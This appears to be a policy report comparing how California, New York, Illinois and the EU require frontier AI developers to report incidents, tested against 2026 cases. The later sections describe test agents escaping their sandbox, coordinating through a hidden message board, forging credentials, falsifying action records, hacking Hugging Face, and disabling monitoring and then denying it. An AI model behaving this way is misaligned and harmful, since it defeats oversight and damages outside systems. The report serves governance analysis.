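The ranking below depends on how well each comparison isolates a measure's effect, and on whether the researchers studied how truthful reports were or something else.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and back-checking them | Randomised experiment: about 80% fewer false reports of compliance | One Indian state, two years, four changes at once |
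| 2 | Sending officials instead of relying on self-audits | Randomised experiment: violations in 54% of visits and 30% of self-audits | Small sample; seriousness of violations unknown |
| 3 | Monitoring at times the organisation cannot predict | Satellite data: dirtier air when monitors were off | Shows that a known schedule fails, but did not test a secret one |
| 4 | Rewarding whistleblowers | Employees exposed 41% of frauds where rewards applied and 14% where they did not | Industries differ in other ways |
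| 5 | Publicising violations | Comparison around a threshold: 73% fewer violations nearby | Measured compliance, not honesty |
| 6 | Giving credit for self-reports | Companies that disclosed later performed better | Companies chose whether to disclose; many disclosures were minor |
| 7 | Adding random inspections, or warning that more are coming | Two randomised experiments: little or no effect | Depends on targeting and penalties |

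Publicity would rank second or third if the aim were safer workplaces rather than truthful reports. The measures in the last row rank lowest because good experiments gave evidence that they did little. Inspections can still be useful, since in Norway the visits themselves reduced later violations, although the announcement did not.

The top three measures all limit the organisation's control over the evidence. In Gujarat, plants no longer chose their auditors, and in Norway an official filled in the form. A secret monitoring schedule would stop a city from timing its clean days to match the monitoring. Credit for self-reports leaves control with the company, which may be why there is weaker evidence that it makes reports more truthful.

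### What does not transfer easily to AI

Pollution is easy to measure. Gujarat limited airborne particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and back-checkers measured them using the same standard procedure. No comparable limit exists for how much an AI model may help someone build a weapon. If a developer reports that its model failed a dangerous task and a second team gets it to succeed, the developer may have lied, or the second team may have been more skilled or spent more time on it. An overseer can penalise a developer for misreporting a test that others can repeat exactly, but proving that a judgement about overall risk was dishonest will be much harder.

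Back-checks also deter lying less when there are few reports. With a 20% chance of a back-check at each plant, an auditor in Gujarat who lied at ten plants had an 89% chance of a visit to at least one. At the same rate, a developer that files two false reports a year has only a 36% chance of facing a back-check. The overseer would probably have to check every important report, which is feasible with perhaps a dozen frontier developers but requires enough qualified people. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and several engineering colleges to choose from. If auditors were assigned to AI developers, as has been proposed, they would have to come from a much smaller pool of people, who may hope to work for the developers later.

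It would be hard to repeat the Gujarat experiment with a dozen companies, or to measure its effect on catastrophes. Suppose each of 12 developers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a reform would halve that chance. Over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 89% without the reform and 94% with it. A decade without a catastrophe is the most likely result either way, so it would be almost no evidence about whether the reform worked. Researchers could learn more from frequent events, such as failed safeguards or security breaches, but a company might report these honestly and still hide a finding that would delay a product.

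Punishment was also more credible in Gujarat. The regulator could shut off a factory's electricity, and often did when readings were extreme. If it had only sent warnings, as the Norwegian agency usually did at first, the new auditors might have reported honestly on plants that were no cleaner.

Whistleblower rewards have an advantage for rare risks, because an employee can report a hidden test result before anyone is hurt. But the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, and there is nothing to recover if a hazard has not yet caused any loss. The reward could instead be a share of the penalty for concealment. At 30% of the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53, it would be $300,000, which may not be enough to make up for losing a career at a frontier developer.

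## What must frontier AI developers report, and to whom?

As of early December 2026, two laws require frontier developers to report safety incidents to a government: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The United States has no federal equivalent, although six companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House.

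Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Four reportable incidents in California

SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

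1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), or modifies or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

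A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

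These definitions leave out a lot. If thieves copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, its developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless it led to an injury or to catastrophic damage. The second trigger seems to require harm on the scale given in the definition, so an AI agent that did $50 million of damage to another company's servers would probably not meet any of the first three categories. Lawmakers narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

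Only the fourth trigger can apply before any harm has occurred, and the developer has to judge whether it applies. Suppose a model switches off a log while working on an ordinary coding task. Engineers might disagree about whether that was deception or a clumsy attempt to finish the job. Even if they agree that it was deception, they still have to decide whether it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nuclear plant operators have to decide whether a condition could have stopped a safety system from working, which is a simpler question.

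The threshold also depends on computation rather than capability. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model as capable as one above the threshold would have no duty to report anything about it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but only the Legislature can change it.

### Deadlines and contents of a report

Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, a developer must report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

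The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. SB 53 does not require the developer to explain the cause, attach logs or describe a repair. Cruise's report to NHTSA was demonstrably false because the form called for an account of what happened after the crash. A developer in California that left out the worst part of an incident could more easily defend the omission by arguing that its statement was short and plain. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

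SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This protects honest mistakes, but it also gives a developer a defence based on its own judgement of the risk.

### What California receives and what it cannot check

When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must use the report to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a framework explaining how it manages such risks.

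A developer does not need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Large developers must instead send the Office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing, and the Office does not have to agree to that schedule.

Because the duty applies to "any" assessment, it covers only those the developer has made, and SB 53 does not say how often or how thoroughly the developer must make them. The developer's framework must explain how it assesses the risk from internal use, and the developer must follow that framework, but it writes the framework itself. A developer that makes one brief assessment a year would therefore have only that assessment to summarize.

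The Office therefore receives full incident reports, which may be very short, but only summaries of internal risk assessments. SB 53 gives it no right to the test results behind those summaries, or to records of near misses and engineers' doubts. Under these rules, a finding like Boeing's ten-second simulator result would reach an overseer only if somebody chose to put it in the summary. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but SB 53 does not entitle the Office to read them.

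Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the portal through which both developers and members of the public submit reports. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. SB 53 does not explicitly require Cal OES to review the summaries of risk from internal use, and it does not give Cal OES the power to demand logs, question staff, test a model or order a repair. Cal OES can pass an incident report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency.

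California's Legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair concern about a report describing how to get around a model's safeguards. But the exemption also means nobody outside government will be able to ask why a report was ignored. Journalists could ask that about the EPA and DuPont's studies of GenX only because the studies were public.

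Starting January 1, 2027, the Office must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so there may be few incidents to aggregate, and a description detailed enough to be useful might also identify the company.

### Whistleblowers and penalties in California

Since the Office cannot inspect companies, employees may be its best check on what companies report. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against a *covered employee* who has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to each person who makes one, and share the disclosures with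 officers and directors each quarter.

If a covered employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and sees a dangerous test result does not qualify. She can rely on California's general whistleblower law if she believes the company has broken a rule, but she may have no protection if the danger is legal. Contractors are not covered either, because lawmakers removed them from the bill. For covered employees, SB 53 protects reports to recipients including the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not reports to the Office of Emergency Services or the press. It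 also offers no reward for reporting.

A large developer that fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

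### New York's shorter deadline and rulemaking power

New York's Governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies California's four types of incident almost word for word, along with its thresholds for computation and revenue.

The incident rules differ most in their deadlines. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

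Suppose a developer notices on March 1 that a model may have tampered with its monitoring, and takes 30 days to conclude that the event meets the definition. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on March 31 and had until April 15 to report it, though a court might disagree. In New York, the 72 hours would start as soon as the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief, perhaps in the first week of March. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation.

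Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising reluctant companies. A developer can submit its internal-use summaries on a different schedule if the office agrees. Large developers must pay for the office in proportional shares, so it should depend less on the state budget than an agency such as the EPA does. They must also file a disclosure statement identifying their owners and contact people.

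The office can make rules, and may consider requiring more information after an incident. This power could matter more than the 72-hour deadline, because the office could ask for causes, logs and repairs without a new law. It is unclear whether the office will do so. The act does not explicitly authorize it to inspect developers or test their models.

The maximum penalty under the RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original figures were $10 million and $30 million. The Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law already protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and since 2022 it has covered independent contractors too.

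### Illinois's audits

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It sets no later start date for incident reporting, so that duty seems to begin when the law takes effect in January 2027. The audits and the duty to publish a framework begin a year later.

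The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same incidents and sets the same penalties as New York's law. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Reporting to both removes one possible delay, because the Attorney General, who can sue, doesn't have to wait for the agency to forward the report. The Act's whistleblower section resembles California's, but it also protects disclosures to the agency.

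From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law, and to any other materials the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material deviation from the rules.

However, the audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements, and incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor could check whether the developer has followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, but the law does not require the auditor to check whether the developer reported them. The omission may be accidental, because elsewhere the act lets developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead only if that rule requires audits of critical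 safety incident reporting.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. SB 315 prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. These safeguards help, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient, and the law does not require anyone to back-check the work.

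The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days and send it to the state, but may redact both versions. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact what they see. The auditor may therefore know of a weakness that the state never sees. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, so officials at least know where to ask questions.

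In practice, the three laws may work as one. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will comply with the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If so, California's 15-day reporting deadline will matter little from January, because a developer that has written a report for New York will have little reason to delay sending it to California.

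### The European Union

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classifies as having "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the act presumed that a model was in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. These developers must report serious incidents and corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office.

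The act says only that they must do so "without undue delay", and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says it is not entirely clear how severe an incident must be. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to make a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, so a theft that causes no harm could be reportable in Europe even though it is not in California. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

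According to the European Commission, developers use a secure platform to send the AI Office their incident reports, safety frameworks and a report on each model. The office therefore holds more information than an American state would. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to request technical documentation, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A developer can also be fined for giving an incorrect or misleading answer.

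The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. If the chance of detection were 20% and the overseer imposed the maximum, the expected fine for not disclosing would be €120 million, so disclosure would save the developer money if it cost less than that. Under SB 53, the same calculation gives an expected fine of $200,000.

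Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected more corrective orders than big fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until it complied could hurt more than a fine. That would fit the experience of FirstEnergy and Cruise, which lost far more from being unable to operate than they paid in penalties.

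The AI Office also runs an anonymous whistleblower channel for people professionally connected to a developer, including contractors. The office's ordinary complaints form does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, so a member of the public who suspects a developer has hidden an incident cannot use it. Companies that build products on a developer's model have a separate channel for such complaints.

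### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29.) One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

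The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026).

On November 6 the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026)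 adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission had not announced formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning them, perhaps for January, but a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

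Any case may depend on whether the AI Act applies to a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers say it covers only models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the rules would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, a developer has no duty under the Act to report a dangerous discovery made in a test that stays contained. California's internal-use summaries could cover such a discovery if the developer treated it as part of a risk assessment.

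Civil society groups argued in an open letter, which Uuk describes, that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked for the EU to have the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office can already legally do some of this, but by early December it had not publicly used its power to evaluate a model.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
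|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three requiring harm | Same as California | Same as California | "Serious incident"; severity unclear in the act |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
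| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Publicity | Reports confidential; anonymised annual report from 2027 | Reports confidential; annual report from 2028 | Reports confidential; annual report from 2029; redacted audits published | Reports confidential |
| Verification | No inspection power in SB 53 | No explicit inspection power; office can make rules | Annual audit from 2028, not covering incident reports | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |
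| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The 24-hour reports in the three states go to whichever authority suits the danger, so they may never reach the agency in the table.

### The federal accord and three proposals

The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Its own approach so far is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

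Reuters reported the accord's first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors could start work under the accord a year before Illinois requires them. As in Illinois, the companies hire their own auditors, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

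Federal standards could still affect what the states receive. All three state laws allow a developer to meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as at least roughly equivalent. New York requires the developer to send it copies of the federal reports. California does not, so its Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving incident reports if it designated such a rule. The standards due in January would qualify only if they required developers to report critical safety incidents under rules about as strict as the state's.

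*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The two federal bills differ in how much access the government would get. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Developers would then have more reason to report evidence, because withholding it might delay their products, but they would also have a reason to present only favourable evidence, as Boeing did when seeking approval for the 737 MAX.

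The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could do a similar job to the NRC's resident inspectors if they could read and understand the developers' internal records. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

A new Congress meets in early January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

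## How did the reporting rules perform in the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it, although California's SB 53 did not clearly require it to tell anyone. The state has since sued OpenAI, but under laws older than SB 53.

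### How OpenAI learned of the attack

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking and put each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, began leaving messages for one another, and found a way onto the internet. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

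The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet against the rules | An internal OpenAI team |
| June 27 | A security tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
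| July 5 | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken control of a software service | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion itself |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 19 | An alert flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
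| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

On July 17, four days after the attack ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

Accounts differ on who discovered OpenAI's involvement. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claimed it learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. OpenAI's own timeline falls between these accounts. The July 19 alert came from OpenAI's monitoring but concerned OpenAI's own network. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face,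 which had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

OpenAI had three earlier chances to stop the agents. On June 27, responders traced the scanning to agents that were using a software service as a message board. On July 5, they treated the takeover of that service mainly as a security fault. They took the service offline, fixed the fault, and on July 6 told JFrog, which makes the software. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by another route on July 8.

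OpenAI took one day to report the flaw to the software's maker. Security teams have long had a routine for such reports, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for disclosing that its own agents had found and used the flaw.

The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". The post also estimates that OpenAI's current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is probably a best case, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

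### What OpenAI disclosed, and to whom

OpenAI's July 21 statement did not mention any of the three warnings. The company described some of the earlier activity at a security conference in early August and gave its dates on August 26. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

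OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI and analysing about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

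OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which left out the sighting in late May and the alert on July 19. It also excluded how it had investigated the incident and how it planned to prevent another. Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but not who at OpenAI knew about it or when. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

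Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions, but an inspector with a legal right to enter would not have had this concern.

### Was the attack reportable under SB 53?

Three of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident clearly do not fit the attack. The definitions covering access to model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither, although "loss of control" describes hundreds of agents attacking another company well.

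The definition based on catastrophic risk requires harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. In AGORA's copy of the law, property includes intangible property, so the private code that agents copied from Hugging Face could count. But Hugging Face did not report a loss close to $1 billion.

The remaining definition, deception, has three parts. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested these parts against the facts known in July and found each one uncertain.

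**The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence is now stronger. Agents forged administrator credentials and worked out how to falsify records of their own actions by making one command look like another. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read those records, and a lawyer could argue that a test scorer is not a control or a monitor.

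**The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** The exclusion for evaluations appears only in this definition and covers only tests meant to produce "this behavior". KQED described it more broadly, writing that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking of an assigned target, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack another company, so this requirement was arguably met.

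**The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because the damage fell far short of mass casualties and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat. But there is a reasonable argument that the incident did satisfy it, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

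A developer could have justified either reporting the attack or staying silent. If the 15 days ran from July 20, a report would have been due on August 4, more than three weeks before the public learned about the falsified records. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need a full investigation to know whether its model was deceptive, although a report is meant to start one.

SB 53 would not apply if the models fell below its computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI has described the main model in the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable public model at the time, but did not give a figure in either of its August 26 accounts.

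A later case looks closer to the deception definition. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). ABC News reported that one agent then falsely denied weakening the monitoring. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. If the agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and the main question would be whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reports to the state are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI made one.

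### The August 10 hearing

CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) transcribes an August 10 hearing on AI and cybersecurity held by two California Assembly committees. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, did not answer yes or no, but said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53.

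Snow did not say which threshold he meant. His answer makes sense if he meant the ones Bauer-Kahan had raised, which were deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses, but it does not settle whether the agents' deception was reportable. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, had told the same hearing that he could not yet legally classify the incident because the company was still investigating. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the law, but it does not address how serious this incident was.

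Snow acknowledged that the state learned of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through voluntary public disclosure. His office had since briefed developers on their duties under SB 53, which had by then been in force for seven months, and had begun writing procedures for responding to extreme AI incidents.

Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced. She was probably right about this incident, since a mandatory report could have been a few sentences long, while OpenAI's technical report runs to more than 35 pages. But OpenAI could decide when to publish and what to leave out.

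Anthropic's experience suggests that voluntary disclosure can also prompt other developers to look for similar problems. Its witness, Kyla Guru, told the hearing that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs after OpenAI's announcement. It found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations because an outside evaluator had left a test connected to the internet. Guru said at least one of the models involved was not a frontier model. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have looked. If OpenAI had instead sent the state a confidential report, Anthropic would have heard about the problem only if an official had warned it.

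### The subpoena and the lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September he announced a subpoena that also covered other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

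Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations.

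The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta can therefore argue that OpenAI's conduct was deceptive or endangered the public, and he doesn't have to show that the attack met one of SB 53's four definitions. He wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Those remedies would threaten OpenAI much more than SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the suit came four months after the attack, and a trial could take years.

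OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong. He cited the technical and independent reports and said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office.

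Both parts of that reply have some merit. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own, and OpenAI has published far more about the Hugging Face attack than any American law required. But OpenAI's attack was much larger than the three cases Anthropic described. A company can also publish a detailed account of one incident while withholding details of others, and that is part of Bonta's complaint.

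### Nineteen published cases, more than 80 admitted

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In October 2026, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-month, most of them from May or June.

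The two figures, 19 and 80, may not count the same kind of event. If they do, OpenAI has published fewer than a quarter of those events. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, as several if each affected service is counted separately, or as 700 if each agent is. The larger figure may also include escapes that never reached anyone else's systems. The Attorney General's introduction to the complaint does not define a loss of control, so subtracting 19 from 80 does not give the number of incidents that OpenAI has hidden. OpenAI's response to the Associated Press did not address the figure of 80.

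An overseer could resolve this with a list of each event's date, affected systems and outcome. SB 53 does not require such a list, because most of the 80 events probably fall outside its definitions. Bonta has tried to get the details by subpoena but says he failed.

In one of the known cases, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in November. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

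How serious the delay was depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. If it did so in June, it took about three months to tell the Australian government. If it discovered the breach only while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack, the reporting delay was shorter, but its monitoring had missed the breach for weeks. SB 53 would not have helped Australia in either case. Even when an incident is reportable, the law does not specifically require the developer to tell the organisation its model attacked.

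### The missing risk ratings

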